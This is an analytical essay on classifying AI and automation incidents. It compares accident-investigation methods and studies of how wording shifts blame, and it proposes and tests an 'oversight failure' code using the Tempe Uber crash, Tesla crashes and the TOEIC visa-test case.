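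A new code could change only the recorded cause. In the pharmacy warehouse, a clerk might record "oversight failure" while colleagues still blame the technician, managers still retrain her, and the telephone still rings. Evidence that a code changes the record therefore does not show that it changes blame, remedies or safety.

### What you look for is what you find

Investigators work from an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. The causes they find reflect that model. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined the models in eight investigation manuals, which generally directed investigators to people, technology, organisation and information. The causes investigators find then typically become the list of problems to fix.

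Suppose the warehouse's accident form has one heading for equipment and one for staff. An investigator inspects the robot, interviews the technician, and records a recognition fault and a missed tablet. If the form also had a heading for the supervisor's other duties, the investigator would have a reason to ask about the telephone.

A category on an investigator's form can therefore bring in new evidence. This is harder for a category in the AI Incident Database, because its annotators work mostly from published news reports. If no reporter asked how an employer checked on its operators, an annotator would have nothing to record under oversight failure, however well that category was defined.

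Changing the form also leaves the investigator's beliefs unchanged. In *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, Cedergren and Petersen (2011) compare national investigation boards and trace investigators' assumptions to both the method and their own understanding of accidents. These assumptions are often implicit. An investigator who thinks accidents come from carelessness could use the heading about other duties to record that the technician should have ignored the telephone.

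### STAMP: accidents as failures of control

In 2004, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an accident model that comes close to treating every accident as an oversight failure. In this model, called Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), an accident happens because people and equipment failed to keep a process within safe limits, which Leveson calls constraints. Each level of a system, from government down to the machine, enforces constraints on the level below and needs feedback on whether they hold.

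One constraint in the warehouse is that no bottle leaves with the wrong tablet in it. The technician enforces it with the stop button and gets feedback from the camera picture. Her managers must make sure somebody is watching the line. They enforce this constraint through her duties and working hours, and they could get feedback by occasionally slipping in a wrong tablet.

An analyst draws these links and looks for flaws in each. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, list three kinds:

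- **Inadequate enforcement:** nobody identified the hazard, the control process does not enforce the constraint, or the people in charge do not coordinate.
- **Inadequate execution:** someone gives the right command, but it arrives late, gets lost or does not work.
- **Inadequate feedback:** the designer provided none, or the information is late, wrong or missing.

The analyst also considers what each person believed about the process at the time. The analysis still includes the technician's miss, along with the managers' failure to find out how often she missed things.

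STAMP suits supervised automation well, since supervisory control is a loop of watching and correcting. But an analyst using STAMP treats every accident as a failure of control, including those in which nobody was supposed to be watching a machine. Calling a crash a control failure therefore explains little until the analyst identifies which part of the control loop failed. Like the manuals, STAMP also shapes what investigators find, because someone who looks for control flaws at every level will probably find some. An article from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists it among the predefined models that have this effect.

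### Eight analyses of the Tempe crash

Stanton and colleagues wanted a method for a proposed British body that would investigate road crashes. They tried eight methods on the Tempe crash, including CAST, the procedure for applying STAMP to an accident.

| Method | How an analyst uses it | What it brought out in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Links decisions and events across levels, from equipment up to international bodies | 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events, including missing standards for testing |
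| STAMP-CAST | Looks for control flaws at each level | Volvo letting Uber disable its safety system; missing government rules; a paved median that looked like a crossing |
| HFACS | Sorts failures under fixed headings at four levels | Uber giving one driver too many tasks and missing risky behaviour; Vasquez's and Herzberg's acts |
| Fault tree | Works backwards through the events that had to combine | Herzberg's crossing, disabled braking and late intervention; behind the last, long shifts, working alone and complacency |
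| Bow-tie | Sets threats and failed defences against consequences | Six threats, including the disabled braking and the phone |
| EAST (broken nodes) | Maps networks of tasks, information and people, and marks weak points | 22 weak points out of 61, including the car's failure to monitor or warn the driver |
| FRAM | Maps functions whose ordinary variations can combine to cause harm | 7 of 13 functions outside safe limits, belonging to Herzberg, Vasquez and the car |
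| STEP | Draws a timeline for each actor | The order of events, with little about the reasons |

Vasquez appears in all eight analyses, and the broader methods add other people and organisations. AcciMap and STAMP-CAST cover all six levels that Stanton and colleagues compared, from equipment to government, while the bow-tie covers only three. Volvo, which the NTSB did not name in its causal statement, appears in the STAMP-CAST analysis because someone had to permit the change to its safety system, and the city's planners appear because of the median.

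Unlike the NTSB, none of the analyses singles out one main cause. In the fault tree, for example, the crash required Herzberg's crossing, the disabled braking and the late intervention, so the tree gives no basis for ranking Vasquez first or last among the causes.

One team ran all eight analyses, so the differences between them do not come from different analysts. But the team knew every cause it had found with the other methods, which probably made the results more alike than eight separate teams' results would have been.

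Listing more causes also does not make an analysis more accurate. The team worked from a short preliminary report and news stories because the NTSB had not finished its investigation. In several of the analyses, the team treated the road as unlit, but the NTSB found that street lights lit it. In the STAMP-CAST analysis, the team wrote that SAE had no standards for road testing, although SAE had published guidelines in 2015.

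The missing evidence also affected a conclusion about supervision. Stanton and colleagues concluded from the STAMP-CAST analysis that the failures mainly involved control rather than feedback. The NTSB later reported that Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom checked the recordings, a clear failure of feedback. STAMP-CAST has a heading for feedback failures, but the team did not yet have this evidence.

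Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap. They acknowledge that it came out best partly on criteria drawn from the work of Jens Rasmussen, who also devised AcciMap. They also rated its practicality themselves. However, one of the rival methods was Stanton's own, so they had no obvious reason to favor AcciMap.

The exercise supports the limited conclusion that analysts list different causes for the same crash when they use different headings. Headings for management and regulation add managers and regulators to the list. Adding a code to a database is a much smaller change than adopting a new method, and it would have its largest effect where the file already contained evidence about supervision.

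### Would two people choose the same code?

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for aviation, already has a level called "unsafe supervision". The name can be confusing because it refers to managers supervising people, not people supervising machines. The level's four headings are inadequate supervision, inappropriate plans for operations, failure to correct a known problem, and violations by supervisors.

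In the Tempe analysis, Stanton and colleagues placed Uber's overloading of Vasquez and its failure to identify risky behaviour by drivers under "unsafe supervision". They placed her own failure to watch the car under "unsafe acts", as a loss of situation awareness and a violation. Counting "unsafe supervision" codes therefore wouldn't show how often people fail to catch a machine's mistakes. The count would include cases in which a manager had failed a worker, many of them with no automation, and would miss a lone operator who looked away under good management.

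"Loss of situation awareness" may also be less of an improvement on "human error" than it sounds. Dekker (2017) lists it among the labels under which investigators still conclude that human error was the cause. His list also includes "managerial deficiencies", so moving the error from an operator to her manager does not resolve his objection. "Oversight failure" could become another such label if annotators choose it whenever a supervisor missed something and look no further.

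A fixed list of codes makes it easy to combine data from many accidents, provided different people apply the codes in the same way. The Tempe crash shows how coders might differ. Stanton and colleagues coded Vasquez's alleged streaming as a "routine" violation, which in HFACS means habitual rule-breaking that managers tend to tolerate. An "exceptional" violation is out of character and not condoned by managers. Nobody knows how common phone use was among Uber's operators, so a second coder could reasonably have chosen "exceptional". The code would then no longer suggest that managers tolerated such behaviour, and would describe only one employee's conduct. The second coder could also have classed the decision to use a lone operator as inappropriate plans rather than inadequate supervision.

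Studies of how consistently people use HFACS have had mixed results. Its developers reported good agreement when they used it to classify US commercial aviation accidents. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested a version adapted by the Australian military in an air traffic control unit and found low agreement, even on the broad categories, where one would expect agreement to be easiest. Coders disagreed with one another about the same incidents, and individuals were inconsistent when they coded them again months later. The study covered only one adapted version in one kind of workplace, but it was closer to everyday use than a test by the system's developers.

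AcciMap, by contrast, has no built-in categories. Analysts can describe whatever they find, but the results depend on their judgment and are hard to combine across accidents. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* recommends developing a set of categories for it. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024) describes the reliability of AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and a newer relative, AcciNet, as largely unknown despite their growing popularity.

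Poor agreement among annotators would make a new database code hard to interpret. If recorded oversight failures doubled in the year after the code was introduced, readers could not tell from the total alone whether supervision had become worse, annotators were noticing failures they used to miss, or the database had hired annotators who read the definition more broadly.

### One dropped tool, three reports

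A report's effect on its readers is easier to test. In September 2017, a fitter working high on an industrial structure in London knocked a heavy tool off a bolt. It fell eight floors, about 16 metres, but hurt no one. The tool had no lanyard, and no mats covered the gaps in the scaffold.

Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Accident Report Interpretation*, gave accounts of this accident to 93 people who worked for construction companies, among them engineers, managers and safety advisers. Each person read one of three reports, chosen at random, and suggested three actions to prevent a repeat. Thirty-one people read each report:

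- **Original report:** the real report on the accident, with identifying details removed. It told a single story that focused on the workers' errors.
- **Systems report:** a one-paragraph summary, followed by the strengths and weaknesses of five parts of the work, such as the briefing and the tools.
- **Workers' accounts:** each person's own story, word for word, with the constraints they described listed as contributing factors.

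The readers made about 100 suggestions for each report. The table below combines some of the researchers' smaller categories.

| What readers suggested | Original report | Systems report | Workers' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything aimed at people | 27 | 8 | 5 |
| Punishment (included in the row above) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes to the physical workplace or to protection against dropped tools | 32 | 42 | 21 |
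| Changes to other working practices, such as site coordination | 32 | 28 | 50 |

Readers of the original report were several times more likely to focus on people, and only they asked for punishment, including one who wanted the mechanical crew dismissed immediately. More than half of their 27 suggestions about people were remarks about what someone should have done, such as using the lanyards, rather than proposals. Without those remarks, the counts for the three groups of readers are 12, 2 and 1, so the difference remains. Most suggestions from readers of the original report were still about the system.

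The systems report and the workers' accounts both drew attention away from individuals, but their readers suggested different remedies. Readers of the systems report made twice as many suggestions about the physical workplace or dropped tools as readers of the workers' accounts, who more often proposed changes to communication and coordination. A guard or a lanyard stops a falling tool even when people are tired or distracted, while a better briefing still depends on them. Readers of the workers' accounts blamed people least but also proposed the fewest direct protections against another dropped tool, so less blame does not necessarily mean more safety.

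The experiment cannot show that wording caused these differences, because the original report also left out background facts that the other two included. Heraghty and colleagues argue that the style itself leads a writer to omit such facts. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Each reader also made about three suggestions, and the researchers treated these as independent in their statistical test, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The four demands for punishment, for example, may have come from fewer than four people.

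### Wording, facts and blame

Experiments with crash news come closer to separating the effect of wording from the effect of the facts. In one published in 2019, Tara Goddard, Kelcie Ralph and colleagues gave 999 people one of three accounts of a car hitting a pedestrian, according to Gizmodo. Hannigan (2021) describes the results in an article for Rutgers University. Readers of standard coverage, which focused on the pedestrian and called the event an accident, tended to blame the pedestrian. Readers were much less likely to do so if the account made the driver the subject of its sentences and used "crash". A third group also read crash statistics and a description of the road. They shifted blame towards the road's design and were more likely to support lower speed limits and changes to the street.

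Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people. In their status-quo article, a car hit a pedestrian in an "accident". The agent-focused article was nearly the same but used the word "collision" and made the driver the subject. The third article added context, including frequent speeding on the road and the lack of a crossing there, and left out the claim that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian. Readers divided responsibility between the driver, the pedestrian and anything else, and answered questions about penalties and policies.

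| Average or share of readers | Status quo | Agent-focused | Agent-focused with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility assigned to the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Responsibility assigned to the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Responsibility assigned to other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Would take away the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Support a safety campaign aimed at pedestrians | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
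| Support more police checks | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| Support a safer street design | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

Changing the wording shifted four to five percentage points of responsibility from the pedestrian to the driver. The effect was real but small, about a fifth of the typical spread between readers. Adding the context and dropping the driver's excuse reduced the pedestrian's share by another 11 points.

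Wording had even less effect on which remedies people supported. Support for the policies did not differ significantly between the status-quo and agent-focused articles. Adding context reduced support for the campaign and increased support for police checks. Support for a safer street also rose, but not significantly, so the evidence that context increases support for structural remedies is weaker than the study's summary suggests.

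Readers who were given context assigned more responsibility to other factors but also to the driver, and more of them wanted to take away his licence or send him to prison. Whether context increases or reduces blame for an individual depends on which facts it contains. In the Tempe case, readers might blame Vasquez less if they learned that Uber had removed the second operator, and more if they learned that she had trained on a closed course with jaywalking dummies. An oversight-failure code with a sentence of evidence attached would probably affect readers more than the code alone, but not always in the supervisor's favour.

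Evidence on whether changing a single word changes what people conclude is mixed. Heraghty and colleagues cite an experiment by Thibodeau and Boroditsky in which people proposed more law enforcement after reading crime described as a "beast", and more social reform after reading it described as a "virus". But von Schneidemesser and Caviola cite a 1999 study by Girasek suggesting that the word "accident" may not have much effect on whether English speakers think a crash was preventable. A database code is a word or short phrase, so it may also have little effect on blame.

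Supervised automation complicates the advice to make the driver the subject of the sentence. Hannigan writes that "a car hit a person" has no place in crash reporting until self-driving cars are available, because it treats an object as if it had acted. In Tempe the car was driving itself. A fair headline has to mention both the automation and the person supervising it, because "driver hits pedestrian" would wrongly suggest that Vasquez was steering, and "self-driving car hits pedestrian" would leave out the person who was supposed to stop the car.

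### From "user error" to "use error"

Medical-device standards offer an example of a changed category. Suppose a nurse means to set an infusion pump to 5.5 millilitres an hour, but the decimal key does not register and the pump delivers 55. A hospital that records "user error" will probably retrain the nurse. The nurse did enter the wrong number, but a different design might have prevented the harm, for instance by asking the nurse to confirm an unusually high rate.

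The international standard IEC 62366, first published in 2007, uses the term "use error" instead of "user error". It defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The drafters dropped "user error" because it suggests carelessness, whereas many such errors come from a poor match between the user, the device, the task and the surroundings. The new term means only that the error happened during use, and leaves its cause open.

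The standard also has a category called "abnormal use" for deliberate acts that go against normal use and are beyond any further reasonable control through the design of the device's interface. Applied to the Tempe crash, this definition would cover Vasquez's streaming of a television show only if no such control could have prevented it. A camera that sounded an alert when she looked down might have been a reasonable control, so the classification would depend on what Uber could reasonably have done as well as what Vasquez chose to do.

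The definition also says that a device malfunction that causes an unexpected result is not a use error. This works for the infusion pump, where the nurse's action and a broken motor are separate explanations, but it fits supervised automation badly. A code for oversight failure would have to allow both a malfunction and a human failure in the same incident.

It is hard to tell whether the new term "use error" changed hospital reports, investigations or designs, because manufacturers did not adopt it on its own. IEC 62366 also requires them to identify how people might misuse or misread a device, and to test its interface with users. If infusion pumps have become safer since 2007, this testing is a more likely reason than the change from "user error" to "use error". To isolate the term's effect, researchers would need to compare manufacturers who adopted only the term with others who also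 met these requirements. The adoption of "use error" is good evidence that a profession can change its vocabulary, but without that comparison it is only weak evidence that such a change makes devices safer.

### From a recorded cause to a safer system

An investigator who finds the right cause may still not recommend the matching remedy. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg and colleagues, 2010) describes the common ideal in which investigators identify causes and then fix each one. Earlier research had shown that cognitive and political biases interfere with this. The paper argues that the factors affecting an investigation go well beyond those biases, and that the factors modern accident models direct investigators to look for in other people's work also affect the investigators' own work.

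The crashes in Tempe and Florida show that recorded causes and remedies can be only loosely connected. Uber restored Volvo's emergency braking almost a year before the NTSB ranked the causes of the Tempe crash, so it did not need a finding of oversight failure to make that change. In 2017, the NTSB recorded a cause that supported limiting where Autopilot worked, and it recommended those limits. But it had no power to impose them, and Tesla's 2023 recall did not add them.

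A code might still help by making a pattern visible to someone who does have that power. NHTSA found its pattern by examining hundreds of Autopilot crashes together, and a consistent code would make such a group easier to find. But the code would improve safety only if someone searched for the pattern, chose a remedy that worked, and could make a company adopt it. None of the experiments with methods or wording followed events as far as the adoption of a remedy. Stanton and colleagues produced a list of possible recommendations for Tempe, and Heraghty's readers wrote theirs on a survey form, so nobody had to carry them out on a building site.

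## How could an oversight-failure code be defined and tested?

A regulator can find a pattern by searching for a code only if annotators apply that code consistently, so annotators need a shared rule. The rule below is a proposal, not an existing standard. For each incident, an annotator answers five questions in order and can record several codes.

| Question | What the coder records |
|---|---|
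| 1. Did anyone have the job of detecting or correcting this kind of failure? | If not, no oversight failure, unless a law or published standard called for someone |
| 2. Did the machine err? | If so, technical failure. If not, no oversight failure, because there was no machine error to catch |
| 3. Did the person have the information, time, ability and authority to act? | If so, and they did not act, human error. If any of the four was missing, oversight failure |
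| 4. Did the arrangement keep the person attentive? | If not, oversight failure |
| 5. Did anyone deliberately break a rule? | If so, deliberate breach, in addition to any other codes |

The job in the first question can come from an employer, a law, a professional rule or terms the person has accepted, such as those in the notice a Tesla owner sees before enabling Autosteer. A passenger who happens to look out of the window has no such job.

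For this purpose, a machine errs if it does something harmful that the supervisor was there to correct, or fails to do something the supervisor was there to cover, even if it met its specification. If meeting the specification ruled out error, a carmaker could argue that a system never designed to detect crossing trucks did not fail when it hit one, which would leave only the driver to blame. If the machine did not err, a coder can still record human error for something the person did, such as steering into a wall.

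The third question is whether an attentive person would have had the information and authority to intervene. A driver who looks away from a clear road still has the information available, but a pharmacy technician whose camera cannot show the imprint on a tablet clearly does not. Authority also has to be usable in practice, so a doctor who may overrule a risk score but fears losing her licence if she does has very little of it.

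The oversight-failure code requires a named provision that was missing or did not work, and that could reasonably have been expected at the time. It might have been reasonable to expect the provision because industry guidance recommended it, competitors used it, or the company once had it and gave it up. A supervisor's lapse alone does not justify the code.

If the camera picture in the pharmacy warehouse is clear but the technician also has to answer the telephone, the coder records a technical failure, a human error and an oversight failure. If the picture is too blurred to show the imprint, the coder leaves out the human error. If the picture is clear and someone else answers the telephone, but the technician has fallen asleep, the coder records a technical failure and a human error. An oversight failure would also require a further condition, such as a fourth consecutive night shift.

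None of these codes is a finding of fault. A separate field would record decisions by courts, regulators or employers, but not criminal charges. For Tempe, it would show Vasquez's guilty plea to endangerment.

### Two harder cases

Tempe and Mountain View are fairly easy to code because the NTSB investigated both crashes fully. A crash in Katy, Texas, is harder to code. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla left a residential street at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

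The driver's account is different. *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (Stempel and Jones, 2026) reports that he told the authorities he was using the system on a delivery run, changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out". Hospital tests found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, according to Covering Katy's *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home*. Those results make his account less likely, but they do not rule out sleep or some kinds of faint. Avila's family has sued Tesla.

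The other case Hoffmann describes is the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), taken for British visas. When voice-recognition software flagged a result as suspicious, the testing organisation, ETS, rejected it only if two of its reviewers agreed.

| | Tempe | Mountain View | Katy | TOEIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's job? | Yes, the safety operator's | Yes, the driver's | Yes, the driver's | Yes, two reviewers for each flagged test |
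| Machine error? | Yes, it misclassified a pedestrian and held off braking | Yes, it steered out of its lane | None shown so far | Yes, unless cheating was extraordinarily common |
| Information, time, ability and authority? | Yes, though she got no early alert | Probably; he had nearly six seconds but no warning | Unsettled | Authority, yes; ability, unknown |
| Kept attentive? | No; she worked alone and Uber rarely checked its videos | No; the car measured torque on the wheel, a poor guide to attention | Unsettled | No; nobody examined the decisions as a group |
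| Deliberate breach? | Probable; phone use against a known rule | Possible; a phone game | Possible; speeding, if he was conscious | No evidence of one |
| Codes | Technical failure, human error, oversight failure; probable breach | Technical failure, oversight failure; probable human error; possible breach | Probable human error | Technical failure, oversight failure; possible human error |
| What public evidence cannot settle | Whether she was watching the show or only listening; how many colleagues used phones | Whether he was looking at the game in the last seconds | Why he pressed the pedal; who or what turned the wheel | How many flags were wrong; whether the reviewers had training |

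On current evidence, the Katy crash is not an oversight failure, because nobody has shown that the software made an error for the driver to catch. However, Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* describes court records in which the software signalled left and began to turn left, before the accelerator went down and the wheel started turning right, towards the house. The account does not make clear whether the driver or the software turned the wheel, and an investigator noted in the criminal complaint that a driver can press the accelerator to go faster while the system remains on. If the software was still steering, it may have made an error.

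If the driver was unconscious with his foot on the accelerator, the coder would also need to know whether the car was checking that he was awake, and what it did when he stopped responding. A full-throttle run towards a house on a 30 mph street raises the further question of whether the car should have limited the driver's command. That question concerns the car's design, even if the software had driven perfectly until then.

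The reviewers' decisions in the TOEIC case were implausible. Out of every 100 recordings, the software flagged 97, and the reviewers declared at least 49 of those invalid. Those 49 decisions could all be right only if about half of all candidates had sent someone else to take the test. If 20 in every 100 had done so, which would be a great deal of fraud, at least 29 of the 49 people would have been innocent, even if the reviewers had caught every cheat.

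No single reviewer could have seen this from one pair of recordings. Hoffmann thinks two biases probably influenced the reviewers: automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is, and anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to a figure or judgment already seen. The second reviewer offered little protection if both people began from the same flag. Keeping decision reviewers attentive therefore has to include keeping them independent of the machine.

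A coder could most confidently say that ETS lacked a check on the totals. It is harder to say what else ETS should have done. Hoffmann notes that explanations of a system's output, which many people expect to reduce overreliance, have sometimes made biases worse. People who know more about AI can also rely on it too little and reject correct advice. A coder should record a safeguard as missing only if there is some reason to think it works.

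### Coding what nobody knows

The AI Incident Database's editors have concluded that such gaps are unavoidable. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) distinguish information that is unavailable to an editor from information that nobody can get. The Katy car's data are unavailable to an editor, but investigators have them and the family's lawyers want to analyse them. It may be impossible for anyone to find out what the driver was thinking when the pedal went down. Information may also be unobtainable because a log never recorded it or because someone destroyed the log.

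Causation is similarly uncertain, because nobody can rerun the evening without the defect to see whether the crash would still have happened. Paeth and colleagues do not think this should prevent incident reporting, since similar uncertainty has not prevented it in aviation or cybersecurity. They recommend methods that allow for uncertainty, such as the "known" and "potential" labels in the database's Goals, Methods and Failures code set.

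An oversight-failure code could use the same labels, with a date on each, because the cause of a crash may still be under investigation when an annotator labels it. After the Katy crash, the NTSB described its findings as preliminary and said it was still determining the probable cause. Covering Katy's *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash* explains this correctly, but The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* opens with a summary that wrongly reports the NTSB as saying "the driver, not FSD, caused" the crash. An annotator with only The Next Web's article would probably enter human error as a known cause.

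Early accounts of a crash can be wrong even about whether anyone was driving. After a Tesla crash killed two men in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, local police thought there might have been nobody behind the wheel. The NTSB later examined the steering wheel and the car's data recorder and found that both the driver's and the front passenger's seats had been occupied. A coder who relied on the first reports would have recorded that nobody was supervising the car.

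Coders also need to agree on what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues discuss a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor can record the scandal as one long event or record the harm to each family separately. In the TOEIC case, this choice affects how the failure is coded as well as how many incidents are counted. A record for one candidate would show two people who agreed with a machine, perhaps reasonably. Only a record that combines the decisions would show that nobody checked the totals.

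### Would two coders agree?

Suppose two coders apply the rule separately to 100 incidents, and each decides whether to record an oversight failure. The figures are invented.

| | Second coder says yes | Second coder says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder says yes | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| First coder says no | 9 | 70 | 79 |
| Total | 21 | 79 | 100 |

The coders agree on 82 of the 100 incidents, but Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.46. Kappa is 1 when coders agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

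Each coder says yes to 21 per cent of the incidents. If they gave those answers at random, both would say yes to 0.21 × 0.21, or about 4 per cent of the incidents, and both would say no to 0.79 × 0.79, or about 62 per cent. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement on about 67 per cent. That leaves 33 points for the coders to gain by judgment, and they gained 15 of them:

kappa = (0.82 − 0.668) ÷ (1 − 0.668) ≈ 0.46

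Most of the agreement is about incidents that were easy to rule out. At least one coder saw an oversight failure in 30 incidents, and both saw one in 12 of those. A researcher who searched either coder's results for the code would find 21 incidents, nine of which the other coder had rejected. Someone who answered no every time, without reading anything, would agree with either coder on 79 per cent of the incidents, but kappa would be zero.

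Kappa depends on how common the code is. If the coders had both said yes to 41 incidents and both said no to 41, with the same even split on the other 18, they would still agree on 82 per cent, but kappa would be 0.64. A database should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa. A sample of 100 is also small, and by a rough calculation, the figure of 0.46 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7.

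At 0.46, the code might be good enough to help someone find incidents worth reading about, but not to show whether oversight failures were rising. To improve it, the coders would need to compare their answers to each of the five questions. If most of the 18 disagreements came from the question about attention, for example, they might need a clearer list of the provisions that could reasonably be expected. If the disagreements came from the question about machine error, they would need a better definition of an error.

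Paeth and colleagues report that repeatedly revising the definitions, examples and procedures for CSET's harm taxonomy reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experiences to the task.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) describes another common procedure. Two of the researchers trained together on a tenth of the 499 incidents, coded the rest separately, and met periodically to settle every disagreement. Because the two coders reached their final codes through discussion, readers cannot tell from those codes whether a third person would have coded the incidents the same way. Estimating that from the coders' work requires the answers they gave before the discussion.

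Two coders can share a bias, so high agreement would not prove that the codes are right. One test for hindsight would be to give some coders a version of each file in which nobody was hurt. For example, the supervisor still looks away for five seconds and the machine makes the same error, but the pedestrian happens to step back. If coders record human error less often in that version, the outcome is influencing their judgment of the conduct. Another test would be to code old incidents from the first week's news, code them again from the final official report, and count the changes.

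### Objections to the code

An "oversight failure" code might become just another name for human error. Agarwal and Nene (2025) come close to this in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, which proposes categories for failures in areas such as telecommunications and energy. The paper lists "oversight errors" alongside design flaws as examples of "human-related AI errors". An annotator could use that category both for an engineer who missed an alarm and for a company that gave her 400 alarms an hour.

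The requirement to name a missing provision is meant to prevent this. A coder who can name only the supervisor records the failure as human error. But someone who wants to find a missing provision nearly always can, especially after a disaster. Requiring evidence that the provision was available and reasonable at the time narrows the choice but still leaves room for judgment.

The oversight-failure code should not excuse misconduct, because a coder can mark it alongside other codes. For example, the coder can record both Uber's failure to check its videos and Vasquez's phone use. The breach code also applies to managers. If a supervisor's employer had knowingly disabled an alert in defiance of its own safety policy, that would be a deliberate breach too. Still, a defence lawyer could quote only the oversight code in court, and no coding rule can prevent that.

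Under this rule, a coder must find a machine error before recording an oversight failure, so every such record also includes a technical failure. This reduces the risk that the code will draw attention away from faults in the machine. An engineer searching for weaknesses in pedestrian detection, for example, would still find the Tempe crash. The drawback is that "technical failure" becomes a broad term. Tesla could fairly object to its use for a system that behaved exactly as its manual described. A sub-label for errors outside the system's stated limits would meet most of that objection and also show how often drivers use systems beyond those limits.

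The hardest objection is that the code could apply to every case with a human present, since somebody could nearly always have stepped in. Asking whose job it was to step in excludes bystanders, but it helps less with people who use AI at work. Li and colleagues looked at cases in which someone presented false information from an AI system in court. They coded these as both "hallucination", because the system stated something false as fact, and "improper use", because the user failed to check it. They considered both failures necessary for the harm.

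Their double coding is a precedent for allowing several codes, and the proposed rule would give a similar result. A lawyer has a professional duty to check what she files, and usually has the time and authority to do so. If she works alone and does not look up the cases, the coder records a technical failure and a human error. An oversight failure would require more, such as a firm that told junior staff to use the software, set them a quota of briefs and assigned nobody to check the citations.

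The boundary is less clear for the many people who use a chatbot with a small-print notice telling them to verify its answers. If that notice makes them responsible for supervising the chatbot, nearly every chatbot error becomes a supervision failure. If it does not, there must be a reason why the notice in a Tesla counts. One difference is that the law requires drivers to watch the road regardless of the notice. A reasonable rule would be that a disclaimer is not enough by itself, but this would exclude some cases that people might want to include.

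A company could also try to avoid the code by assigning nobody to supervise the machine. The exception in the first question is meant to prevent this by letting a coder record an oversight failure if a law or published standard called for a supervisor and the company did not provide one. Where no such rule exists, harm done by an unsupervised machine would count only as a technical failure.

### What reporters would have to disclose

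Coders cannot answer the five questions from most news reports, so the code would depend on companies and agencies disclosing more.

| To establish | A reporter would have to disclose |
|---|---|
| Whose job it was | The supervisor's role, who gave it to them and what they were told to look for |
| Whether the machine erred | The software version, and a timed log of what the system detected and did |
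| Whether the person could act | When the problem became visible, what alerts they received, which controls they had and what happened to people who overruled the machine |
| Whether the arrangement kept them attentive | Other duties, hours since the last break, how the system or employer checked attention, and how often |
| Whether there was a deliberate breach | The rule, evidence that the person knew it, and how often others broke it |

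The record should include checks that found nothing, which Uber did not log. Reporters should also say how often supervisors had caught the same kind of error before. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether supervisors miss one such error in ten or one in a thousand.

Existing forms, including NHTSA's crash reports, contain little of this. Agarwal and Nene compared the basic records of two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, as of September 2024. Neither had a field for the cause of an incident, its severity or the software version. The AI Incident Database's basic record also had no field for the system's name or purpose. Their proposed schema would add all of these, which would help to establish whether the machine erred, but none of its 30 fields is about the person supervising the machine.

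Even thin reports can be useful when companies have to file them. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility after four crashes were reported under the agency's standing order. It has since upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. Four reports were enough because they showed a common feature, the conditions on the road ahead, but the same forms would not show a shared weakness in supervision.

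A field for the remedy would also help researchers see whether anyone changed the arrangement afterwards. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works*, used a language model to search 9,705 news articles about AI incidents for the actions people took in response, and found explicit actions in 6,893 of them. The new categories they added included "avoidance and denial". News coverage can therefore supply part of this information, though an announced remedy may never be carried out.

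Companies have good reasons to resist. If a firm admits it checked its operators only twice a year, anyone suing it can use that as evidence, and video of a supervisor's face is personal data. As a compromise, companies could give the full evidence to an investigator in confidence and publish only the answers to the five questions. Li and colleagues mention that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, was developing a confidential repository of AI incidents. But confidential evidence is hard for outsiders to check, so to rely on the public codes they would have to trust whoever held it.

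### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties correspond closely to the questions about whose job it was to supervise and whether that person could act. Where the duties applied, a coder could use them to judge whether a provision was missing.

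For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The TOEIC case, in which two people also had to agree, shows how little this can achieve.

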